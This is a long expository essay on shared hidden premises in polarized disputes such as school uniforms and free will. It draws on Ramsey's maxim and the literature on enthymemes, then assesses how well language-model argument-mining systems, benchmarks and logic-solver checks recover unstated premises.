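# Can language models find the hidden premises that both sides of a polarized dispute share?

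## What a shared hidden premise is

A hidden premise is an assumption that an argument needs but does not state. Most everyday arguments have at least one, since people leave out whatever they expect their listeners to grant. In a long-running dispute, the two camps sometimes leave out the same assumption. A shared hidden premise is one that both camps' arguments need and that both camps accept when asked about it. Once it is stated, the camps may find that they already agree about what would settle the question, or that their whole dispute rests on a shared mistake.

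People have long looked for such premises by hand, and language models might be able to automate the search. A language model is a computer program that developers adjust, using very large amounts of text, until it predicts well how a text continues. It then writes by adding one likely word or word fragment at a time. Further training gets it to follow instructions, so a user can paste in two opposing arguments and ask which unstated premises they share. Judging the answer requires first defining what would make it right.

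### Two disputes

Two parents disagree about school uniforms. One argues that uniforms reduce bullying, so schools should require them. The other argues that uniforms do not reduce bullying, so schools should not require them. (The disputed policy comes from Sabien's *Double Crux*, an essay on a technique for productive disagreement.)

The parents disagree about whether uniforms reduce bullying and about whether schools should require them, but neither factual claim implies a policy by itself. The parent in favour needs to add something like "schools should require uniforms *if* that reduces bullying", and the parent against needs "schools should require uniforms *only if* that reduces bullying". Together, these premises amount to the assumption that the policy should be judged solely by its effect on bullying.

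If both parents accept that, they agree on quite a lot. They have both set aside cost, tradition and what the children want to wear, and they disagree only about whether uniforms reduce bullying, which researchers can study. But the "if" and the "only if" are logically independent. A parent might think that less bullying would be reason enough to require uniforms, and that saving families money would also be reason enough on its own. That parent accepts the "if" and rejects the "only if", so the two parents would not share the premise, even though it fits both their arguments. A study that found no effect on bullying would not change that parent's mind.

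The free-will dispute has a different structure. Determinism is, roughly, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including human choices. A hard determinist holds that determinism is true and concludes that nobody is ever morally responsible for anything. A libertarian, in the non-political sense, holds that people are sometimes morally responsible and concludes that determinism is false. Both assume that determinism rules out moral responsibility. Compatibilists deny this and hold that a person can be responsible for an act even if the past and the laws of nature fixed it in advance.

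The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) defines these positions in terms of free will rather than responsibility, and warns against treating the two as the same. Someone might think that free will is compatible with determinism and still hold, for other reasons, that nobody is responsible. The entry acknowledges that many contemporary philosophers use the labels for claims about responsibility, and the argument has the same structure under either definition.

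Whether a premise is hidden depends on the argument, since the same proposition can go unstated in one argument and be the main topic of another. This premise has a name, incompatibilism, and a large literature for and against it, so it isn't hidden in a philosophy seminar. It is hidden when one person says "his brain made him do it, so we can't blame him" and another replies "of course we can blame him, so it can't all be his brain", because both assume it without stating it.

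### The pattern

Side A's stated premises and a hidden premise *h* together support a conclusion *c*. Side B's stated premises and the same *h* support a conclusion incompatible with *c*. Neither argument works if *h* is removed without a replacement.

In the uniform example, let *R* be "uniforms reduce bullying" and *P* be "schools should require uniforms". The shared premise *h* is then "*P* if and only if *R*". One parent infers *P* from *R* and *h*, and the other infers not-*P* from not-*R* and *h*.

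For free will, let *D* be determinism, *M* be "people are sometimes morally responsible", and *h* be "not both *D* and *M*". The hard determinist starts from *D* and concludes "not *M*", while the libertarian starts from *M* and concludes "not *D*". Their full positions, "*D* and not *M*" and "*M* and not *D*", contradict each other, but their conclusions alone do not, because a world could have some chance and no moral responsibility. Unlike the parents, each philosopher uses all of *h*, because "if *D* then not *M*" and "if *M* then not *D*" are both equivalent to it.

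The role of *h* depends on whether the parties' stated premises contradict each other, as they do in the uniforms case. One parent is wrong about bullying regardless of what anyone thinks of *h*, and *h* determines which evidence would settle the policy. If the parents rejected *h*, they would still disagree about bullying, but that disagreement would no longer decide what schools should do.

In the free-will case, the stated premises, *D* and *M*, are compatible unless *h* is true. A person who rejects *h* can accept both, as soft determinists do when they believe in determinism and responsibility. Rejecting *h* dissolves the dispute in the sense that neither side has to give up the premise it started from, but some disagreement may remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another position, impossibilism, which holds that free will is impossible for creatures like us whether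 or not determinism is true. An impossibilist who rejected *h* would still deny free will.

### Ramsey's maxim

The advice to look for such premises deliberately is usually named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. In *Universals*, Ramsey (1925) examined the supposed division of everything into particulars, such as Socrates, and universals, such as wisdom. Bertrand Russell and the logician W. E. Johnson both accepted this division and tied it to the grammar of subject and predicate, but they disagreed about whether a quality can ever be the subject of a proposition. Johnson thought it could, as in "Unpunctuality is a fault". Russell thought it couldn't, and would have read that sentence as "for all *x*, if *x* is unpunctual, *x* is reprehensible", where unpunctuality occurs only as a predicate.

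Ramsey found objections to both theories but could disprove neither. For disputes like this, he offered the heuristic maxim that the truth lies in some third possibility nobody has thought of yet, which we can find only by "rejecting something assumed as obvious by both the disputants".

Ramsey had in mind the assumption that the two terms in a proposition must function in different ways, one as subject and the other as predicate. "Socrates is wise" and "Wisdom is a characteristic of Socrates" state the same fact, but Socrates is the subject of only the first sentence. Which sentence a speaker picks depends on whether the speaker is more interested in Socrates or in wisdom. Ramsey concluded that no fundamental classification of objects could rest on the distinction between subject and predicate.

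When Ramsey applied the maxim to the dispute over universals, the third possibility turned out to be a well-motivated "we don't know", which is less than the maxim seems to promise. He said himself that his argument was not immediately conclusive and only threw doubt on the basis of the division between universals and particulars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) lists several critics, among them Elizabeth Anscombe, Peter Geach and Michael Dummett, who objected that one can negate a predicate but not a name. "Not wise" is a predicate, but "not Socrates" names nobody, so perhaps subject and predicate differ after all. Fraser MacBride has replied on Ramsey's behalf that negative predicates, on Ramsey's view, do not stand for any constituent of the basic facts. *Ramsey's Universals* (Doherty, 2012) reads Ramsey's essay as an indirect attack, which targets the reasons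 that led people to the theory of universals and remains agnostic about whether the world contains both kinds of object.

Later writers added the condition that the shared premise be false. *Affinities and Antinomies in Jurisprudence* (1964), an article in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, presents "Ramsey's Maxim" as the claim that parties to a prolonged dispute often agree on a premise that is fundamental to their argument and false. The "often" is a sensible hedge. The added condition would exclude the uniforms case if bullying is the only thing that should count.

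The article cites the philosopher Renford Bambrough, who supplied one of the cleanest examples of a dispute that dissolves. *Family resemblance and the problem of universals* (Hommen, 2025) describes this dispute, which is about why we call all games "games". The realist thinks that the practice has an objective justification, so all games must have something in common. The nominalist thinks that games have nothing in common, so the practice has no objective justification. As Bambrough read him, Ludwig Wittgenstein rejected their "joint claim" that there can be no objective justification without a common element. For example, five objects might each have four out of five features, with each object lacking a different one. No feature is common to all five objects, yet their resemblances are real and the grouping is not arbitrary. Without the joint claim, one can accept both that the practice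 has an objective justification and that games have no common element, just as the soft determinist keeps both *D* and *M*.

Even here, the solution may be only partial. Hommen agrees with critics that Bambrough went too far in applying the point to every general term. Wittgenstein himself allowed that some concepts, such as cardinal number, have strict boundaries.

### When there is nothing to find, or nothing wrong with it

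One objection is that in many disputes one side is simply right. The fatalist argues that if there are already truths about what I will do, then I must do it, and so I have no free will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally agree that this is a mistake. The fact that I *will* stay at home tomorrow doesn't mean that I *must*. The fatalist's opponents were right to begin with, so they don't need a third possibility. Looking for an error common to both sides would waste time and might make the fatalist seem partly right. Cases like this are easy to forget after reading a few elegant examples of disputes resolved by rejecting a shared premise, and Ramsey gave no estimate of how often his maxim succeeds.

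A shared premise can also be real and true. The philosopher Moritz Schlick tried to dissolve the free-will problem by exposing a confusion behind it. He argued that people think causal laws compel us because they confuse laws that prescribe, like those of a government, with laws that only describe what happens, like those of science. In his view, clearing up this confusion removes the apparent conflict between causal law and responsibility.

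Campbell (1951), in *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?*, replied that Schlick had picked the wrong premise. Campbell argued that people usually think determinism rules out responsibility because they believe that responsibility requires the ability to act otherwise, and that nobody could have acted otherwise if every act belongs to an unbroken causal chain. This reasoning doesn't depend on confusing two kinds of law, so someone can fully accept Schlick's distinction between them and still hold it.

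Campbell also attacked Schlick's replacement for the traditional view, which was that asking who is responsible means asking whose motives punishment can improve. By that standard, a dog that steals the chops is morally responsible, since punishing it may well improve its conduct, and a dead person is responsible for nothing. Campbell took our ordinary judgments to show that we do demand a freedom that breaks the causal chain. The dog and the dead person are good counterexamples to Schlick's account, but they don't establish incompatibilism, as Campbell acknowledged, because other philosophers had given other accounts of responsibility. The exchange shows that a diagnosis can fail either because the parties don't hold the premise the analyst attributes to them or because they hold it and are right.

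### Four conditions

So a proposed premise has to meet four conditions to count as a shared hidden premise. Falsity is not among them.

1. *It is unstated.* Neither camp's argument, as given, contains it.
2. *Both arguments need it.* Without it, or without some part of it, the stated premises do not support the conclusion.
3. *Both camps accept it.* People on each side agree to it when someone puts it to them in plain words.
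4. *It is not trivial.* A reasonable person could deny it, and denying it would make a difference to the dispute.

Applying the need condition takes judgment, because several different additions will often repair the same argument and someone has to choose among them. The acceptance condition depends on the people as well as the text. If an analyst reads both parents' arguments and writes down "the policy should stand or fall by its effect on bullying", that is a guess. If one parent hears it and says "well, no, cost matters too", the guess was useful, but the premise is not shared. The parties also can't be relied on to volunteer a premise they do share. Ramsey remarked that many people, formerly himself included, had held a related doctrine about complex universals without thinking to doubt it.

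The triviality condition is needed because any two people who argue share an enormous number of assumptions. The parents both assume that schools exist, that "bullying" means roughly the same thing to both of them, and that a policy cannot be both right and wrong in the same respect. Their arguments depend on these assumptions, and both parents would accept them if asked, but pointing them out would not help them settle the dispute. The premise about bullying is not trivial, because plenty of sensible people reject it, including any parent who worries about the price of a blazer.

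### Three things it is easy to confuse with it

A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's conclusion. A double crux is a statement that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both. Sabien's technique is a procedure for finding one. In the uniforms dispute, the double crux is "uniforms reduce bullying". The parents disagree about that statement but share the unstated premise that makes it matter to the dispute. That premise might well be a crux for each parent, since either could change their mind about uniforms if they gave it up, but it can't be a double crux while they both accept it.

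A false dilemma is an argument with a premise that offers too few options. Typically the arguer assumes that one of two claims must be true when both could be false, like someone who insists that an urn holds either ten marbles or eleven when it might hold two. A shared hidden premise can also be the premise of a false dilemma. The hard determinist and the libertarian share the premise "not both determinism and responsibility", which is logically equivalent to "either determinism is false or nobody is responsible", so a compatibilist can fairly accuse them of sharing a false dilemma. But a shared hidden premise requires two camps, while one person can commit a false dilemma alone. It can also have any logical form and may be true, whereas the either-or premise of a false dilemma is false by definition.

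Linguists use "presupposition" more narrowly than "assumption". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) defines it as information that speakers mark linguistically as taken for granted, apart from the main content of what they say. "The principal regrets requiring uniforms" presupposes that the principal required them. So does "The principal does not regret requiring uniforms", and one of the usual tests for a presupposition is whether it survives negation in this way. Such tests won't find the parents' premise about bullying, because no word in "uniforms reduce bullying, so schools should require them" marks it. That premise links the reason to the conclusion. But a shared hidden premise can also be a presupposition. If two teachers argue about *why* uniforms reduced bullying at their school, the wording of the question presupposes that bullying fell, and both of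 their explanations depend on that, though it may be false.

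## Recovering the unstated premises of a single argument

To compare the hidden premises of two camps, we first have to recover them from individual arguments. This is sometimes easy. Suppose someone says, "This wine can't be Port. If it were, it would be sweet." The speaker has obviously left out "this wine isn't sweet", because the conclusion doesn't follow without it. The speaker probably also believes that all Port is sweet, but that belief supports the stated premise. A hidden premise is a "gap-filler", which connects the stated premises to the conclusion, while a belief that supports a stated premise is a "back-up". Burke (1985), in *Unstated Premises*, takes both terms from the philosopher Robert Ennis.

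Logicians call an argument that leaves out a premise or its conclusion an enthymeme. Most enthymemes are harder to complete than the one about the wine.

### Too many premises fit

Take the parent who argues that uniforms reduce bullying, so schools should require them. Any one of these additions makes the conclusion follow:

1. If uniforms reduce bullying, schools should require them.
2. Schools should require any clothing that reduces bullying.
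3. Schools should require whatever reduces bullying.
4. Schools should require uniforms.

An addition like the first can make any argument valid. It has the form "if the stated premises are all true, then the conclusion is true", and logicians call it the associated conditional. It adds nothing new, because anyone who doubted the argument will doubt the conditional for the same reasons. The fourth addition also makes the argument valid, but it assumes what the parent set out to show.

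The conditional "if *S*, then *C*" is the weakest premise that fills the gap. A premise *X* fills the gap when *S* and *X* together entail *C*, which happens exactly when *X* alone entails the conditional. Infinitely many stronger premises also fill it. It seems reasonable to require that the stated premises still be needed to reach the conclusion, which excludes the fourth addition, but Burke shows that infinitely many candidates remain. For any statement *T* that entails *C*, the premise "either *S* is false or *T* is true" meets this requirement.

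Being generous to the arguer doesn't usefully narrow the choice of premise either. Ennis advised analysts to choose the most plausible gap-filler. But a statement can't be more probable than something it entails, so no candidate is more plausible than the weakest one, which is the conditional "if the stated premises are true, so is the conclusion." The logic textbook section *Implicit Premises* tells students to supply a premise that narrows the gap without committing to more than necessary. Taken literally, the advice about commitment also favors the conditional.

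This complicates the uniforms dispute, because the premise that the two parents seemed to share combines the associated conditionals of their arguments. The "if" half comes from one parent's argument and the "only if" half from the other's, and neither half adds information about the argument it came from. The claim that both parents accept both halves is informative, but nobody can establish it by reading either argument alone.

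An analyst needs a reason to add a premise more substantial than the conditional. Hitchcock's *The Problem of Missing Premisses* describes a procedure for constructing such a premise. Aristotle's example is the argument that Doreius has won a crowned contest, since he has won at the Olympics. The analyst first writes the conditional, "if Doreius has won at the Olympics, then Doreius has won a crowned contest", and then replaces the repeated term, "Doreius", with a variable. The result is "everyone who has won at the Olympics has won a crowned contest", which Hitchcock calls a covering generalization. Applying the same procedure to "uniforms" gives the third addition in the list.

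The method works less well on an argument made by a woman who called a radio phone-in about a wife who wanted to go to dance clubs without her husband. The caller argued that the wife wanted to know she still had sex appeal, that the husband either lacked it or didn't need to know whether he had it, and that he should therefore let her go. Generalizing every repeated term yields something like "people should let others do what they want if the others have a reason that they themselves don't share". The caller probably didn't believe anything so sweeping. The argument itself doesn't determine which terms to generalize or how far, so someone has to decide. Hitchcock proposes generalizing as far as context and plausibility allow.

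A drawback of that policy is that a counterexample to the general premise may not refute a narrower one. Burke makes this objection to a similar policy from Thomas Schwartz. For example, "Schools should require whatever reduces bullying" is easy to refute, because keeping every child at home would reduce bullying, but that objection does not refute the parent's argument about uniforms.

### What an argument needs and what its author used

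Part of the trouble is that "what is the missing premise?" can mean two things. Ennis distinguished *needed* assumptions, which would have to be added to make the argument a good one, from *used* assumptions, which the arguer actually reasoned from, consciously or not. Analysts look for needed assumptions to find out how good a case the stated premises could support. Ennis treated a claim about a used assumption as an explanatory hypothesis about a person, so the analyst should pick the assumption that best explains why this speaker said these words in this setting.

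The premise that best repairs an argument may differ from the one the arguer holds, and different evidence bears on each. Suppose the best available repair of the parent's argument is "schools should take cheap and harmless steps that reduce bullying". The parent may never have thought about cost. Perhaps the parent believes that children ought to look alike and mentioned bullying because other people care about it. The parent's other remarks, or the answer to a direct question, might reveal this, but the sentence about uniforms and bullying can't.

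Calling an unstated premise "needed" is also a strong claim when so many others could complete the argument. *Necessary Assumptions* (1999) cites a textbook by Ennis and Stephen Norris which holds that no unstated assumption is logically necessary to an argument and advises teachers not to ask for one. The essay defends the opposite view, as do the makers of tests such as the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The logic above suggests a compromise. Any repair of the parent's argument entails the conditional, so whatever follows from the conditional is needed in the strict sense, and some of what follows is worth knowing. For example, if schools *should* require uniforms, then presumably they are entitled to tell children what to wear. Every repair carries that commitment, and some families would reject it. A premise that appears in only some repairs, such as the principle about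 cheap and harmless steps, is just one way of making the argument work.

Analysts usually use the principle of charity to help them choose among repairs. Under this principle, they prefer the interpretation that makes people's statements true or their reasoning sensible. In *A New Approach to Charity*, the philosopher Trudy Govier traces the principle to Neil Wilson, who proposed it in 1959 as a way to work out what a name refers to. W. V. Quine applied it to translating an unfamiliar language. Donald Davidson went furthest, holding that we can't understand other people at all unless we assume they are right about most things.

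Govier thinks that this is too much charity and recommends a moderate amount. She borrows a five-level scale from Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett, which runs from "don't assume in advance that people are irrational" to "never interpret people as irrational". She stops at the middle level, which allows calling people irrational only with an empirically justified account of what they are doing instead. Thagard and Nisbett's example of excessive charity comes from Hegel, who wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. A sufficiently charitable translator could remove the contradiction even though Hegel intended it.

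The danger of substituting a more reasonable premise for the one a person holds is greater in a polarized dispute, where each side already finds the other's real reasons strange. An analyst who replaces "children ought to look alike" with "schools should take cheap steps against bullying" has improved the parent's argument but no longer describes the parent's reasoning. An invented premise may also make the two sides look closer than they are. Govier, in *The Problem of Missing Premises*, compares a reconstructed argument to a portrait, because a portrait's beauty doesn't show that it resembles the sitter.

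### Does the argument have to become valid?

So far we have assumed that filling the gap in an argument means adding premises until the conclusion follows with certainty. This assumption rests on deductivism, the view that all good arguments are deductively valid, meaning that their premises, if true, guarantee their conclusions. Govier argues against both deductivism and the habit of reconstructing arguments this way.

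Any argument can be made valid by adding a premise, so a strict deductivist never finds a bad inference and has to treat every fault as a false premise. In 1970 Garrett Hardin argued that the state could acceptably sterilize a woman after the birth of her *n*th child. His argument starts with *n* at 20, which he thought would shock nobody, and lowers it until the population stops growing. Govier thinks the inference is mistaken because a limit of 20 children differs enormously from one low enough to stop population growth. A deductivist has to attribute a further premise to Hardin, perhaps that whatever is permissible in an extreme case is also permissible in a less extreme but socially significant one. This makes the argument valid, but critics can then attack a principle that Hardin never stated and might have rejected.

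Deductivism also handles analogies and generalizations from experience badly, since they were never meant to give certainty. It is laborious too, as Govier found when she tried to make a two-step passage from a history of science valid without using the conditional. She added five premises and still wasn't sure they were enough.

Lewis Carroll had found a deeper reason to stop adding premises. In his dialogue, a tortoise accepts "*A*" and "if *A*, then *Z*" but refuses to accept *Z* until Achilles writes down another premise, that if both are true, then *Z* is true. Achilles writes it down, and the tortoise asks for another premise linking all three to *Z*. These requests would never end, so at some point a reasoner must follow a rule of inference without also stating it as a premise.

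Govier concludes that an argument's missing premises should never include its conclusion, its associated conditional ("if the premises are true, the conclusion is true"), or general principles of method, such as "similar cases should be treated alike" behind an argument from analogy. Truths about the meanings of words don't count either when the argument is already valid without them. This leaves only assumptions that bear specifically on the argument. Even then, finding a gap requires first judging what type of argument it is and how that type ought to work. Govier therefore distrusts claims that an argument clearly has a particular missing premise.

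Hitchcock doubts that arguments usually leave out a premise. In samples of real arguments, the conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in only 6% of those from scholarly books and 7.7% of those from callers to radio talk shows. He concludes that logicians have too narrow an idea of what follows from what, rather than that more than nine in ten arguments are incomplete. One of his reasons is that people who reason this way, even silently to themselves, aren't aware of leaving anything out. On his account, the covering generalization is a rule that permits the step from premises to conclusion, and the critic should ask whether that rule is acceptable and would also hold in cases that haven't occurred.

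When looking for common premises, it makes little difference whether "schools should require whatever reduces bullying" is a premise or a rule, because somebody can ask the parent about it either way. But Hitchcock's remark about awareness limits what the answer shows. A "yes" is good evidence that the parent accepts the sentence now, and weaker evidence that the parent relied on it before anyone brought it up. A shared hidden premise requires only that both sides accept it.

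### A pipeline for mining arguments

Argument mining means automatically extracting claims, premises and the links between them from text. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) describe a system that does this in twelve steps, most of them separate prompts to a language model. They prefer many small prompts to one large one because models tend to lose track of the overall structure, and because the instruction "find the argument" is too vague to give consistent results.

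One of their examples is an argument that a teacher will have to pass every student. Students who fail will drop out, and the college's board doesn't want to lose their fees. The teacher might be able to fail students if the college put academic merit first, but the director has told a meeting that financial balance is the absolute priority.

The system first uses a prompt to extract every statement that contributes to the argument. Optional steps then merge statements that repeat one another and rewrite each one so that it makes sense alone, with names in place of pronouns. For the teacher argument, this produces six statements.

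Next, the system links the statements. It uses one prompt to identify the main conclusion and another to find which of the remaining statements support or attack it. It then treats each of those statements as a conclusion and looks for its premises, continuing level by level. It considers only unplaced statements, so no claim can support itself in a circle. Later steps attach any leftover statements and determine whether several premises support a conclusion jointly or independently. Another step separates attacks on a claim from attacks on an inference. If someone says "the lawn is wet, so it rained", then "the lawn isn't wet" attacks the premise, while "the sprinkler was on" accepts the premise but attacks the inference.

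The result is a graph whose nodes are statements and whose arrows show support or attack. Before finishing it, the system goes through the inferences and prompts the model for plausible premises that the author left out. For the teacher argument, the model added that a board that doesn't want to lose the fees will act to stop students from failing, and that the teacher has to do what the board wants. The second premise is a valuable addition because a stubborn teacher with a secure job could prove it false.

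The model found an even better premise in an argument about beavers. The author reasons that beavers build complex dams without any accumulated culture, so God must inspire them. The model made the unstated premise much easier to question by spelling it out: divine inspiration is the correct explanation of any complex animal behaviour that neither nature nor culture can explain.

The system should filter its output as a last stage, but it doesn't. Pirozelli and colleagues warn that the model may add trivial or self-evident statements that somebody has to remove afterwards. Their own examples show this. For an argument about the cause of the universe, the model wrote the same premise twice, word for word. For an argument that some thieves can't have passed a guard, it wrote five premises, four of which are variations on the idea that a serious, well-trained guard stays awake and notices people.

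Govier's exclusions would make a reasonable first filter. A program could fairly easily remove duplicates and restatements of the conditional or the conclusion. Removing whatever is "too obvious" is riskier, because the premises to look for under Ramsey's maxim are among those people readily accept. The triviality condition is therefore a better test than obviousness.

Two annotators rated the premises for 42 arguments on a scale from 1 to 3, judging whether the necessary premises were adequate, missing or redundant. The average score was 2.86, and the annotators gave identical scores 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but the arguments averaged only 332 characters and came from a textbook that teaches argument structure. Because the annotators judged whether the premises completed the argument, the scores measure needed assumptions and are not evidence of what any author had in mind.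 Pirozelli and colleagues also found that the graphs varied considerably from run to run, as one would expect if many reconstructions are acceptable.

The system did worse on longer texts. To compare it with earlier work, the researchers ran it on two standard datasets with the implicit-premise step switched off. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of the system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. On persuasive essays by students, the system scored 33 out of 100 at finding the components, while a 2022 system built for the purpose scored 85. At finding the links between components, it scored 0.4, compared with 56 for the 2022 system.

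Much of the shortfall comes from strict scoring, which counts a component as wrong if its boundaries are off by a word. Under a looser standard of overlap, the score for finding components in the essays rises to about 82. Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty with exact boundaries in *ArgBench*, a benchmark of 46 argumentation tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.21 out of 1 at dividing web discussions into argumentative and non-argumentative pieces, and the best model they trained specifically for the task scored 0.27.

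To find hidden premises, a system needs the right links between an argument's components, but the components' exact boundaries hardly matter. If a link is wrong, the model will be asked to justify an inference that the writer never made, and it will probably produce something plausible. When the researchers supplied the correct components, their system scored 52 for links in abstracts of medical trials. The older system scored 40, but it had to find the components itself. On the student essays, which are more like what people write in political disputes, the new system scored only 23 even with the correct components, while the older system scored 56.

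### Choosing between two candidates

Open questions with many acceptable answers are hard to score. One solution is to make them multiple choice, as Ivan Habernal and colleagues did in 2018 with the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Each item contains a claim, a reason for it and two candidate premises, only one of which makes the reason support the claim. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) reproduces an item in which somebody argues that comment sections have not failed, because comments add a lot to an article and are a pleasure to read. The candidate premises are "Comments sections are a welcome distraction from my work" and "Comments sections always distract me from my work".

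Systems soon did well at choosing an argument's unstated premise from a set of candidates. In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao found that the high scores came from superficial cues in the candidates' wording, which let a program pick the right premise without processing how it related to the argument.

Recent models score even higher. Ajjour and colleagues included the 2018 task in their benchmark and report F1 scores averaged over the two possible answers, where guessing would give about 0.5. With four solved examples, Meta's Llama-3.3-70b scored 0.91, Alibaba's Qwen3-32b 0.88 and Mistral-22b 0.78. Without examples, they scored 0.87, 0.85 and 0.65. Four examples give a model little chance to learn a dataset's quirks, so cues probably explain less of these scores than of those in 2019. But the items have been public for years, and the models may have seen them in training.

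Instructing the models to reason step by step lowered the scores of the two strongest, to 0.55 for Llama and 0.67 for Qwen. The drop is partly an effect of the set-up. The researchers capped these answers at 300 tokens (words or word fragments) and gave each unfinished answer a random label. Qwen reached this limit before answering in 78% of the items across the benchmark's reasoning tasks. Llama sometimes did not use the required answer format.

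Choosing the better of two premises is much easier than thinking of one. ArgBench also has four datasets on which the model must write the missing premise itself, but the scoring, which measures how similar in meaning the model's sentence is to a reference answer, is too crude to show much. The published figures average these four datasets with six other writing tasks, and they range only from 0.79 for the weakest combination of model and prompt to 0.87 for the best. A similarity score penalizes a good premise that differs from the reference. It would also probably give a high score to "Comments sections always distract me from my work", which shares most of its words with the correct answer. Ajjour and colleagues acknowledge that such automatic scores are unreliable and paid people to rate a sample of the models' writing, but the sample consisted of counterarguments.

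### Checking a generated premise with a logic solver

Another way to score a premise is to test mechanically whether the conclusion follows once the premise is added. *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, August 2026) combines a language model with a program that does logic.

The language model, DeepSeek v3.2, receives a stated premise, a claim and a label indicating whether the premise supports or attacks the claim. It writes either a single intermediate premise or a chain of six short steps. The researchers always drop the sixth step, because it tends to repeat the claim.

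A parser then turns each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, and a translator turns the graph into a logical formula. "A tiger is walking in the cage" becomes two facts joined by "and": a tiger does the walking, and the walking happens in the cage.

These formulas would almost never connect if taken strictly, since "a tiger is walking" and "a tiger is moving" use different verbs. So the system measures how similar two facts are in meaning and treats them as the same if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The two tiger facts score 0.85, above a threshold of 0.6. Another small language model flags facts that conflict, such as walking and sleeping.

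Finally, a solver checks for consistency. If the premises can't all be true while the claim is false, the premises entail the claim. If the premises and the claim can't be true together, they contradict it. If neither holds, the solver labels the pair neutral.

The test used 420 pairs from a collection of short argumentative texts that experts had marked up, with 140 pairs each for support, attack and no relation. Guessing would be right about 33% of the time. With no added premise, the solver labeled 43% of the pairs correctly. Adding one generated premise raised this to 51%, and a chain of four steps gave the best result, 55.5%. A fifth step lowered accuracy slightly. Feng and Hunter chose the similarity thresholds on the same 420 pairs, so these figures are probably a little optimistic.

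The prompt included the label, so the model didn't have to work out whether the premise supported or attacked the claim. Neutral pairs received no generated premises. As the chains grew, the share of attack pairs that the solver labelled correctly rose from 0.31 to 0.52, and the share of support pairs rose from about 0.34 to 0.51. For neutral pairs it stayed at 0.63. The three groups are the same size, so overall accuracy is the average of these shares. It rose from 0.43 to 0.55, and the entire gain came from pairs whose label was in the prompt.

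Generating chains for the neutral pairs too would have been informative, because a longer chain gives the solver more facts to match and might have let it "prove" links between unrelated statements. The experiment shows that a model can write a premise to fit a given link, and that the result passes a mechanical check about half the time, though parser errors may explain some of the failures. It doesn't test whether the author of the text held the premise.

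Feng and Hunter's earlier paper, from March, gives another reason for caution. It tested a similar system on 250 items from the 2018 task, in which adding the correct premise should make the claim follow. The solver confirmed that the claim followed for 28% of the items with no added premise, and for only 29% with the dataset's correct premise. Adding one premise written by DeepSeek raised the figure to 48%, and adding three raised it to 56%. The dataset's correct premises are likely more useful than these results suggest. The check probably favors short, explicit sentences that repeat the vocabulary of the premise and the claim, and DeepSeek was instructed to write short statements leading from one to the other.

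The same prompt also asked DeepSeek for a second chain, from the same premise to a conclusion that was neutral towards the claim or opposed to it. DeepSeek produced that chain too, so a tidy chain from someone's premise to their conclusion is poor evidence that they reasoned that way.

In an example from the August paper, the premise is that landfills produce a lot of odour, and the claim is that they are a bad way to handle our trash. When asked for a single unstated premise, the model wrote that odour is a negative environmental impact, which is roughly what most people would guess. When asked for a chain of premises, it wrote that odour indicates poor decomposition, that decomposition releases harmful gases, that the gases pollute the air, and that polluted air harms human health. Chains of this length got the best score, but they can go well beyond what the arguer meant, which here may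 have been only that landfills smell bad.

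## Working out whether both camps hold the same premise

Suppose a model has gone through many arguments on each side of a dispute and produced a list of hidden premises for each camp. To find what the camps share, a program can group statements that look like paraphrases and then check whether the statements in each group make the same claim. Someone must then show that people in both camps accept that claim, because its appearance in both lists doesn't establish that they do.

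### Comparing the two lists

Programs usually group sentences by similarity of meaning. An embedding model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, and the program groups sentences whose lists are close.

This can join premises that share only their wording. Two parents might both assume that school rules should be fair, but one means that every child should follow the same rule, which favours uniforms, while the other means that no rule should be harder on poor families, which counts against an expensive blazer. Two camps might also both assume that the law should protect freedom, where one means freedom from interference and the other means people having the money and time to do what they want. A simple check is to replace the ambiguous word with what each camp means by it and compare the sentences again.

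Grouping can also fail to match two statements of the same premise when their wording is very different. For example, "No child should be able to tell whose parents are rich" and "family income is nobody's business at school" could express the same assumption but share almost no words.

A stricter test is whether each statement entails the other. The hard determinist's "if determinism is true, nobody is responsible" and the libertarian's "if anyone is responsible, determinism is false" pass, so they are the same premise. Two camps can also share a premise when the entailment runs only one way. Suppose the hard determinist had made the stronger assumption that nobody is responsible for an act that earlier events helped to cause. This entails the libertarian's premise but doesn't follow from it. Both camps would still share the libertarian's weaker premise, which is enough for both arguments.

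The uniforms dispute is harder because one parent's "if" and the other's "only if" don't entail each other, so a program that looks for matches will find none. It has to combine the two into an "if and only if", and then someone has to ask each parent about the half their own argument didn't use.

Entailment can also make sharing too easy. Any two premises *A* and *B* both entail "*A* or *B*", so every pair of camps shares a premise in this sense. The shared premise is usually useless, like "either schools should require whatever reduces bullying or children should choose their own clothes". The need and triviality conditions have to exclude such premises.

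In *Finding Common Ground*, Heller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested six language models and concluded that the models can reliably detect agreement in debates between simulated participants. But this was agreement in stance, the position a speaker takes on the issue. Opposed camps disagree in stance by definition, whether or not they share a premise, so the result doesn't show that models can detect shared premises.

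### Key point analysis

The closest established method is key point analysis, which summarizes many arguments as a short list of points and counts how many arguments match each one. Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues (2020), in *From Arguments to Key Points*, had a professional debater write up to seven points per side on 28 topics without seeing the public's arguments. Eight crowd workers then marked which points each argument contained. For 72.5% of the arguments, at least 60% of the workers agreed on a match. On a proposal to ban homeschooling, for example, 61 arguments in favour matched the point that mainstream schools are essential for social skills, and 28 arguments against matched the point that parents should be permitted to choose.

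The researchers then trained programs to do the matching, using about 24,000 pairs of an argument and a key point. Comparing words alone gave an F1 of 0.35. A language model called BERT reached 0.53 after training on general examples of entailment and 0.68 after training on the pairs, so entailment was evidently related to the task but not the same as it. Allowing up to two matches per argument raised the F1 from 0.68 to 0.73.

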